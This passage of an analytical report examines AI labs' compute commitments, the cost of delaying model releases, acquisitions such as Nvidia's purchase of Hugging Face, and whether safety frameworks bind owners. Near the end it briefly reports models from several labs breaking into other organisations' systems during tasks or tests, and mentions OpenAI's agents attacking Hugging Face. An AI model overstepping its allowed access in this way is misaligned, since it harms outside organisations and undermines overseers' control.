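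The totals also count different things. The New York Times arrived at $807 billion by adding up what the contracts in the October prospectus could cost, including the SpaceX agreements that Anthropic can cancel (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Anthropic's total in early November was $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments whose amounts the contracts don't fix.

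The amount due in a single year is more useful than these totals for judging a pause, because most of the money falls due years from now. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, or about $17.7 billion a quarter. This figure comes from the amendment of 10 November, which also raised the overall total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

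### What would a three-month delay cost?

Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished new model for three months, and its revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $16.96 billion. Assume also that the $70.7 billion covers all of Anthropic's computing and falls due in four equal parts, and that Anthropic can't cancel or postpone any of it.

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.52 billion, including $9.86 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). That leaves about $7.7 billion for everything else.

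On these assumptions, Anthropic would take in $17.0 billion and pay out $25.4 billion over the three months, a shortfall of $8.4 billion. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost the same as in June. The public offering then raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The delay would use about 4% of the combined $211.3 billion.

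The table, in billions of dollars, extends the example to a year. The last row applies if revenue drops to half its third-quarter level and stays there.

| Case | Revenue | Computing bills | Other costs | Shortfall | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, flat revenue | 17.0 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 202.9 |
| Twelve months, flat revenue | 67.8 | 70.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 177.8 |
| Twelve months, half the revenue | 33.9 | 70.7 | 30.6 | 67.4 | 143.9 |

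The delay causes only part of the $8.4 billion shortfall. Like Alder in the invented case, Anthropic owes its computing bills whether or not it launches anything, so the delay costs it only the sales that the new model would have added. If the launch would have raised quarterly revenue by $5.4 billion, as much as revenue rose in the third quarter, Anthropic would still have been $3 billion short without the delay.

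The example is probably too pessimistic about three months. Anthropic's other costs include commissions, which fall when sales do, and probably some share-based pay, which uses no cash. People familiar with its finances said it was bringing in more cash than it spent, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. The example also leaves out $14.8 billion of unused bank credit and the $26 billion private share sale.

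The $70.7 billion may include Anthropic's rent to SpaceX only up to the first date on which Anthropic could leave, in which case keeping those machines all year would cost more.

Revenue might not stay flat. The third quarter gives some indication of what happens when Anthropic's models fall behind. thezvi describes it as a rough patch in which users disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47%, though it had more than doubled the quarter before. Anthropic released models in that period, so it is an imperfect test of a delay, but it suggests that customers don't all leave within weeks of a better model appearing elsewhere.

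### What changes after twelve months?

A year-long pause would give customers much more time to switch to other developers. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, so Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue if only a few left. But it could lose half its revenue for a year and still have more than $140 billion.

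The bigger problem comes after the first year, when the bills grow. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, about $381 billion remains for the next three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

If a year's delay left revenue permanently at that level, Anthropic would be short by about $80 billion a year. The $177.8 billion in the table's second row would cover that shortfall for a little over two years. Nobody expects revenue to stay flat for that long, but the calculation shows how much Anthropic's payment commitments depend on growth. Anthropic can easily afford one late model, but it could not afford several years of slower progress unless customers kept buying more of its existing models or suppliers agreed to wait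 for their money.

At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that he leaves a margin for slow growth because Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. EconoTimes reports that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that he sees only about a one in ten chance of growth being slower than that.

If Anthropic has kept to that rule, it should still be able to pay if a delay slowed its growth from good to mediocre. But he described the rule before Anthropic signed its 2026 contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. His slow scenario may also have assumed that Anthropic would keep releasing models at its usual pace.

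### Money that comes with conditions

Some suppliers have agreed to help Anthropic pay its bills, but they can withhold part of the money or charge more for it if Anthropic's business slows.

Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030. According to Zinner, that amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the listing. Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses certain targets, which Anthropic says it has always beaten. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the targets.

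A test based on the past twelve months of revenue responds slowly to a delay. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September was roughly $35 billion, and more than four-fifths of it came from the last two quarters. If quarterly revenue then stayed flat for a year, the twelve-month figure would still rise to about $68 billion as the earlier, smaller quarters dropped out. Anthropic would therefore probably not lose Google's money over a three-month delay, unless the targets rise very steeply.

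Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion. According to Mint's *Explained*, each step becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. Delaying the release of a finished model wouldn't affect Anthropic's access to this money, but a long pause in training could if Anthropic decided it needed fewer chips and took them more slowly.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in older loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements cover sales of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon could repay itself from the sales money before it reached Anthropic.

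The largest offer is from Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic. It will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (a form of debt) in place of quarterly rent. Anthropic gets no cash for the notes, so it can't use them to pay salaries or Amazon's bill. They carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt.

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom, interest on the notes rises to 13% and Broadcom may exchange them for shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $400 million a year. The discount would let Broadcom exchange $1 billion of debt for shares worth about $1.18 billion.

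A delay long enough for Anthropic to miss the revenue conditions would therefore raise the cost of its chips when it could least afford it. But the increase would be small compared with the company's other costs, and only a serious fall in revenue seems likely to trigger it.

Broadcom would also lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. In October 2026 several banks and the investment company Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic defaults, and could owe as much as $43 billion. It therefore has good reason to agree to postpone a payment if Anthropic would otherwise default, but also to ask when Anthropic will release its next model.

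### Delaying a release or pausing training

Delaying a release and pausing training leave different machines idle. When Anthropic delays a finished model, it loses sales of that model but can continue its research and train the next one. Pausing training lets it keep selling its existing models, but it then needs another use for the machines that were training new ones.

If Anthropic paused now, it shouldn't be hard to find other work for the computing power this freed. Serving customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. Moving a tenth of the research capacity to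 customers would give them about a quarter more.

A training pause could therefore bring in money for a few months, if the chips suit both training and serving customers and enough customers are waiting. This helps explain how OpenAI and Anthropic could pause some of their training in 2026 without obvious financial strain. A pause becomes costly later, when competitors have better models and customers are no longer waiting to use the old ones.

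The same shortage reduces the revenue Anthropic loses by delaying a release. If customers already use all the capacity Anthropic can offer, a new model runs partly on machines that older models would otherwise use. By delaying it, Anthropic loses only the difference between what the new model and the older ones would have earned.

That difference can still be large, because newer models often do more work with the same machines. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Without such a model, Anthropic would serve fewer customers or pay more to serve them. The loss would also grow if a competitor released a better model in the meantime and demand for Claude no longer exceeded Anthropic's capacity.

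A safety problem can rule out the cheaper option of pausing training while continuing to sell models. Anthropic could probably keep selling Claude if it paused training because it couldn't stop a model from breaking into other systems. But if it found that the models already on sale were unsafe, it couldn't use the idle machines to serve customers, and it would lose revenue while still owing all its bills. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was a mild version of this, since Anthropic still had other models to sell.

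### What Anthropic tells investors about waiting

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's mission may mean delays, but it states the need for growth more bluntly: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. Anthropic also expects its revenue growth to slow over time. Considered alone, these financial pressures would give a director a strong case for launching on schedule.

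According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan in the prospectus is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't. On that reading, a long training pause could slow the development of later models as well as hurt sales of the next one, because each model is supposed to speed up work on its successor. A pause would also make the large computing orders harder to justify, since most of Anthropic's capacity goes to research.

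On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei made the much stronger promise that it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. He said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the listing put the company in a stronger financial position.

Anthropic's public offering alone raised enough to pay the coming year's computing bills, with nearly $9 billion left over. UA.News also reports that Anthropic expects the listing to give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of finance. With that much cash, Anthropic could delay a launch without first asking Google or Broadcom for help.

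His promise is harder to reconcile with thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The two are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model that fails its tests but refuses to fall steadily behind its competitors. The contracts fit that position, since Anthropic can afford to delay one model but has promised its suppliers too much money to keep falling behind. Anthropic could break the promise without breaching any contract, and an executive who wanted to launch early could always decide that he was confident enough.

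### OpenAI's bills and its postponed listing

OpenAI also has enormous computing plans, but it hasn't gone public, so outsiders can't compare its bills with its cash in the same way. Its best-known plan, Stargate, is a $500 billion project whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. That figure isn't comparable to the $518 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus, which counts only Anthropic's own spending.

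OpenAI has depended heavily on one supplier, Microsoft. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to the accounts discussed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore collects money from OpenAI whether or not a new model comes out on time.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing before Sam Altman said it wouldn't happen in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. The listing is unlikely before 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

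Staying private makes it easier in one way for OpenAI to delay a model, because it has no public share price to fall and doesn't have to publish weak quarterly results. But it also goes without the kind of money Anthropic raised in November. If its computing bills outgrow its revenue, it has to persuade private investors to cover the difference, and they will probably want to know when the next model is coming. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during such a fundraising round, so the need for money didn't force that launch.

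## What happens to a lab's commitments when a larger company takes it over?

Anthropic and OpenAI can raise tens of billions of dollars to pay their computing bills. Smaller labs usually can't, and several have sold themselves to a large company or let one hire most of their staff. Such a lab's promises about testing or openness may then remain with a company that no longer builds models, or depend on a new owner that never made them.

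### Hiring the lab without buying it

In March 2024 Microsoft took over most of the work of Inflection, a Californian lab with a chatbot called Pi, without buying the company. It licensed Inflection's technology and hired most of its staff, an arrangement called a licence-and-hire deal.

Two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, moved to Microsoft with most of the lab's roughly 70 employees, and Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, so Inflection could keep using them and license them to others. The price was reportedly about $650 million, including a small part for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its name, its models and its chatbot, Pi. Its new chief executive, Sean White, turned it towards selling AI to businesses, and told TechCrunch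 that November that it had stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

In July 2023, eight months before the deal, Inflection and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including a promise to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release. Because Microsoft didn't buy Inflection, the commitments remained Inflection's. But they applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and Inflection soon stopped building those, so it could keep its commitments without doing anything.

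Microsoft had also signed the White House commitments, so Suleyman's team happened to move from one signatory to another. If a non-signatory had hired them, they could have built a similar model without any duty to test it, and nobody would have broken a promise. British competition officials dealt with this problem in their own field by treating the hired team as a business that Microsoft had acquired, but the White House commitments had no such rule.

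Amazon's deal with Adept, another small lab, followed much the same pattern in June 2024. Google's deal with Character.AI that August was different because the founders and some of the researchers went to Google, while most of the staff stayed to run a chatbot service with many teenage users. Character.AI remained responsible for those users after losing the people who knew the technology best. A mother in Florida sued both companies over her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge let claims against both go ahead. Google therefore faced claims in court even though it hadn't bought Character.AI, but the judge hadn't decided whether it was liable.

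Nvidia has since used the same kind of deal on a much larger scale with Groq, an AI chip maker unrelated to xAI's Grok. According to Yahoo! Finance's *Nvidia strikes $20 billion deal to acquire Groq assets*, Groq's founder and president joined Nvidia to work on "the licensed technology". Groq promised that its cloud service would run without interruption under a new chief executive, but it was about to lose many of the employees it needed to keep that promise. The head of an investment firm that had backed Groq described the deal as a $20 billion purchase of the company's assets, which sounds more like a takeover.

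### What Nvidia promised about Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Hugging Face runs a website that hosts more than 3 million AI models published by developers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached Nvidia, although Fortune (2026) reported that the company described itself as close to profitable.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a blog post that Nvidia would keep Hugging Face "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and continue to support open models "from every model builder". He also said developers would remain free to choose their cloud provider and chips, and would not have to use Nvidia's.

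Huang gave no end date for these promises and named nobody who could enforce them. A developer who lost access in 2029 could cite the post but would struggle to sue Nvidia over it. The purchase agreement may contain firmer terms, but the other parties to it are Hugging Face, which Nvidia will own once the sale closes, and Hugging Face's present shareholders, whom Nvidia will have bought out. DeepMind's founders had the same difficulty with the agreement they reportedly won from Google.

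The wording also leaves Nvidia room to let developers use any chip while making the hosted models run fastest on its own, as people on social media pointed out, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Huang promised nothing about data. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia will be able to see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. That would be useful to Nvidia as a developer, since it has itself published more than 500 models on the site.

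Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its word. Michael Monaghan, a fund manager, told Axios that staying neutral between chip makers is what keeps developers on the platform. If Nvidia favoured its own products too openly, developers could publish elsewhere. That incentive would weaken if Hugging Face became so dominant that developers had no good alternative.

Nvidia made a similar promise after an earlier purchase. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers, and some AI specialists worried about their access. Nvidia promised to keep the software open and supported, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. The article reports these fears but no case in which Nvidia cut anyone off, which is mildly reassuring, though less than a year had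 passed since the purchase.

### What the owner of a hosting site can control

Nvidia could refuse to host a lab's model on Hugging Face, but it would gain no vote at the lab and so could not order it to release one. If Nvidia refused, the lab could put the files on its own website, but it would lose easy access to Hugging Face's 18 million users. Without that access, a small lab's release might go unnoticed.

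The site's owner also matters when a developer wants to restrict a model. Hugging Face lets developers keep files private or approve each user before they can download anything. A lab that relies on those controls has to trust whoever runs them, which after the sale would be a subsidiary of Nvidia, a company that builds competing models. The lab would want to know which Nvidia employees could access its unreleased weights, and Huang's promise of openness doesn't cover this.

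His promise to support open models from everyone is not a safety commitment. If outsiders found that a published model gave detailed help with cyberattacks, a careful host might take it down even if the developer objected, but a host that had made this promise would have an excuse to leave it up. Even taking the model down would not recover the copies people had already downloaded, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2.

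### A promise whose author resigned

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, ten weeks after making the promise. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that developers and industry watchers wondered whether Nvidia's next leader would care as much about open models. Delangue wrote that Hugging Face, which was about to lose its independence, would "keep fighting for open-source AI", but he didn't point to any term that would bind Huang's successor.

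Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, which made the question moot. But for those few days, people who had relied on his blog post had to guess at the views of the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, whereas a binding promise would have applied no matter who held the job.

Delangue later said that the change of leadership hadn't derailed the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Of the $12.93 billion, about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion would go into shares to keep employees from leaving. Hugging Face's staff could pressure Nvidia to keep its promise by threatening to quit, but that will be harder if quitting means giving up those shares.

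The purchase had not closed by early December 2026. Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. NDTV reports that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm its rivals. Such inquiries are routine and may not lead to action, but Nvidia has dropped a purchase over regulation before. It agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020 and later gave up, citing "significant regulatory challenges".

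### How Cursor lost a supplier

A takeover can also make other businesses less willing to work with the company that was bought. SpaceX bought Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor offered users OpenAI's models, for $60 billion in shares. The Indian Express reports that within weeks OpenAI announced it would end this access in November 2026, because it couldn't be sure SpaceX would respect the contract.

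OpenAI's worry is understandable, because Cursor handles large numbers of its models' answers every day and SpaceX owns xAI. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers to use those answers to develop competing models. Another possible motive would have led to the same announcement. OpenAI might also have been glad of a reason to stop supplying a competitor's new subsidiary, particularly one owned by Elon Musk, who had taken OpenAI to court that spring.

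OpenAI restricted who could use its models because a customer had changed owners, not because the models had become more dangerous. Cursor had less choice of models after the sale. It had been able to offer whichever model its users liked best, but it became more dependent on its owner's models and on suppliers that had good relations with its owner. If xAI delayed a version of Grok, the delay would now affect Cursor more, which gives SpaceX another reason to want Grok released on time.

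Hugging Face could lose partners in a similar way. Rival chip makers use the site to test and promote their hardware, and they may not want to rely on it once Nvidia owns it. They could leave even if Nvidia kept every promise, just as OpenAI cut off Cursor because of what SpaceX might do.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, according to state records, and made no public announcement at the time. It merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

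xAI had dropped its public purpose almost two years before the takeover, so the takeover can't have ended it. Musk controlled the company, and no independent body held a share that could block the change. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit controlled the business, and pressure from two state attorneys general made the company abandon its plan to end that control.

xAI's safety framework, which it published in August 2025, was weaker still as a legal matter. It was company policy, and xAI could rewrite it before the sale just as SpaceX could afterwards.

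The person with the final say didn't change either, because Musk ran both xAI and SpaceX before and after the merger. Several people who might have argued with him left, and by mid-February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had gone. Some had left long before SpaceX was involved, so the merger explains at most part of the departures.

The merger did change the business around the lab. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so xAI no longer has to depend on Grok sales and money from investors. SpaceX also does a great deal of work for the US government, so it might hold back a model that threatened those contracts, or release one quickly because an agency wanted it. xAI's record on safety reports was already poor when Musk owned it separately from SpaceX, which is a reason not to attribute too much to the new parent.

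### Which promises outlast a sale?

The form of a promise matters mainly because it determines who can complain when the new owner breaks it. The table lists the main examples, including one older Nvidia purchase.

| Promise | Form | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection's safety testing | Voluntary commitment | Nobody | Stayed with a company that stopped building advanced models |
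| Hugging Face's openness | Blog post | Nobody directly | Untested, as the sale had not closed |
| xAI's public purpose | Legal form | Its directors and shareholders | Dropped before the sale |
| Nvidia's use of Arm's designs | 20-year licence | Nvidia | Survived the failed purchase |
| Fair supply after Nvidia bought Mellanox | Regulator's condition | China's competition regulator | Regulator alleged a breach five years later |

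Contracts tend to last when each side still wants something from the other. When Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, it told investors that it had forfeited $1.25 billion paid in advance but kept its Arm licence. Nvidia had a strong reason to insist on that contract, however, because it protected Nvidia's own business. A promise to test models for the public's benefit needs an outsider willing to sue to enforce it, and labs rarely sign contracts with such people.

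A commitment in a company's charter is harder to ignore than one in a blog post, but a buyer with all the votes can usually remove it. The commitment is safer if someone else holds a share that the buyer can't vote, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust do. None of the acquired companies discussed here is known to have had such an arrangement.

A regulator that attaches conditions to a takeover can enforce them, and it doesn't answer to the buyer. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law in connection with that deal. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so the regulator's motives may not have been purely legal, but Nvidia could not dismiss the complaint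 the way it could dismiss one about a promise made in a blog post.

The Justice Department could ask for something similar before Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, when Nvidia has the most reason to agree. It would probably ask for equal treatment of rival chips and models, because its merger officials' job is to protect competition. Such a condition would make Huang's promise enforceable, but it wouldn't ensure that Hugging Face removes a dangerous model. If officials wrote it carelessly, Nvidia might have to prove that a removal wasn't aimed at a competitor.

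## Do safety commitments and laws hold whatever the owner wants?

A lab can more easily refuse its owner or a partner if it can point to a rule that it isn't free to break. Suppose Northgate, the software company that rents Alder its computers in the invented case, presses Alder to cut short its three-month delay. If Alder's published policy forbids a launch until the model passes certain tests, its chief executive can answer that the decision isn't hers to make. If the policy leaves the matter to her judgement, she has to defend the delay as her own choice.

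Safety frameworks could set release rules that hold whatever the owner wants, and some laws now give these frameworks legal force. But companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them.

### What the frameworks require

Most of the seven companies in the table published a framework after promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

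| Company | Edition | Who decides | What happens if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Google's internal governance bodies | General release waits for their approval |
| Meta | February 2025 | Senior managers | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Staff made responsible for particular risks | xAI "may" shut a system down temporarily |
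| Microsoft | February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Development and deployment pause |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Senior leaders | No deployment above set thresholds |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Senior managers, advised by a safety group; a board committee can halt a release | No release at "High" without safeguards; safeguards during development at "Critical" |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |

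Microsoft and Meta have the firmest written rules, since each promises to stop work on a model whose worst risks it can't reduce. Such a promise is easy to keep until a company has built a model dangerous enough to trigger it, and Microsoft was getting its best models from OpenAI when it wrote its framework.

Several companies' safety commitments can also weaken if competitors are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it can judge a model less dangerous once a competitor has released one with the same abilities.

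A safety framework also can't bind a company that didn't write it, so OpenAI would need a licence clause to control a copy of a model that Microsoft already has.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its pause rule

Anthropic once had a rule at least as firm as Microsoft's. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

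It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic won't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, asking why Anthropic should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

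Anthropic must now delay a model only if the model is "highly capable" and one of two other conditions holds. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The other condition is met if Anthropic has a clear lead, with no competitor about to build a highly capable model, or if every competitor that has one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

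Suppose Alder adopted these rules and built a model of this kind. If it were a year ahead, it would have to wait until it could make a strong case for safety or until its lead disappeared. If two companies were level with it and both were careful, Alder would have to match their precautions before launching. But if one of the two were careless, neither requirement would apply and Alder would be free to launch. Northgate would probably press hardest for a launch in this last case.

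Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic and also competes with it. If Anthropic were holding back a model under this policy because it had a clear lead, Google could end that duty by catching up. It could do this without votes or a contract, and even if it didn't want Anthropic to launch.

Anthropic has since narrowed the trigger. Under the July version, even if AI tools dramatically speed up research, the model doesn't count as highly capable as long as other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the narrower trigger among five changes to the policy since the previous report.

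The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) says it added a sentence to that effect in April, after readers found the February text unclear. That freedom lets a chief executive delay a model, but it doesn't give her a requirement to cite when a partner objects.

### What the trust gained

The current policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which otherwise can only replace directors, a near-veto in one situation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the resulting decisions about development and release, then inform the board and the trust.

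If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. That argument is the most tempting excuse for releasing a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi is scathing about the rewritten policy as a whole but counts these vetoes among the few parts likely to matter.

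However, the trustees approve reports, not launches, and Anthropic can release models between reports. The policy also doesn't specify who decides when the argument about competitors is important enough to need the trustees' approval. After consulting the trust, the board can change the policy without its consent. Since April, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Those powers partly answer the objection that the trustees lack the technical knowledge to challenge managers.

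Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out Amazon and Google. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so a model could be on sale before anyone reads their comments. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version of the report omits important information.

Under the policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, to see whether they fit it. A diligent officer could strike out a delivery date before Anthropic signed. Contracts can also limit what the public learns, because Anthropic may remove material from a Risk Report to meet its obligations to other companies. It discloses the removal, but readers may not find out that a partner's contract was the reason.

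### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

thezvi replies that people made important decisions in reliance on the old policy, and that breaking it will make future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, before it broke the rule in practice.

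Karnofsky is right about the policy's text. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It has also changed rules it found awkward. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished a set of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

But a rule that a company can rewrite still gives it some protection against pressure from a partner. Under the old policy, an Anthropic executive who gave in to Amazon over an unsafe model would have had to break a public promise or get the board to withdraw it. Either would have been embarrassing and taken time. Under the new policy, the executive could give in without breaking any rule, provided the model wasn't highly capable and Anthropic kept its other protections in place.

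There is no sign that Amazon or Google asked for the change. The reasons Anthropic published are about its competitors, though an investor who wanted new models sooner would have welcomed the change.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic used its freedom to pause. Amodei announced that it would delay its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its protections. He might extend the delay if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

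The reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson describes a later release, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes a delay in training. A delay in training would probably cost Anthropic less at first than a later release.

Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step to hold Anthropic to "a higher standard of safety". It is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's managers than about what its policy requires. They were willing to disappoint new shareholders within two weeks of taking their money. But Anthropic could easily withstand a six-week delay, and Amodei announced it in an essay calling for laws that would slow his competitors too.

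### Have the companies kept their word?

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the leading developers. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

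The two labs without a parent company got the highest grades, but only slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, both funded by a large company, was wider. Meta had published the weights of its best models, which made some safeguards impossible, and Anthropic's founders had set it up with safety as a selling point. Either fact could explain a difference in grades even if ownership had no effect. xAI wasn't part of SpaceX at the time.

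In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence alone to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which means the researchers found no public proof of good security. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because companies had to publish a framework by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR found that twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework six months later.

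All these scores reward disclosure, so a company that writes good documents can outscore one that takes more care but publishes less. The hacking incidents of 2026 are a useful check on the scores. Models from labs both with and without a parent company broke into other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed in August that Muse had done so during a test, and Google said in September that Gemini had got into three companies in May, KTVU reports.

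The companies differed more in how they told the public. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before reporting its three cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed weak operational security and its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it planned an independent review by METR. Google disclosed its cases about four months after they happened, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. A large company with a well-known brand has more to lose from such news, so ownership may have contributed to the delay. But this is a single example, and Google may have needed time to establish the facts.

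There are too few leading AI developers to isolate the effect of ownership. The best comparison would be one lab before and after a takeover, and xAI is the only leading developer that has recently changed owners. Elon Musk ran it both before and after, so we can learn little from it about what a new owner would do.

Competition explains much of the same behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have very different owners, yet both wrote frameworks that allow exceptions when competitors are careless. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, an independent lab like Anthropic and a subsidiary like Google DeepMind would both hurry, whatever Amazon or Alphabet wanted.

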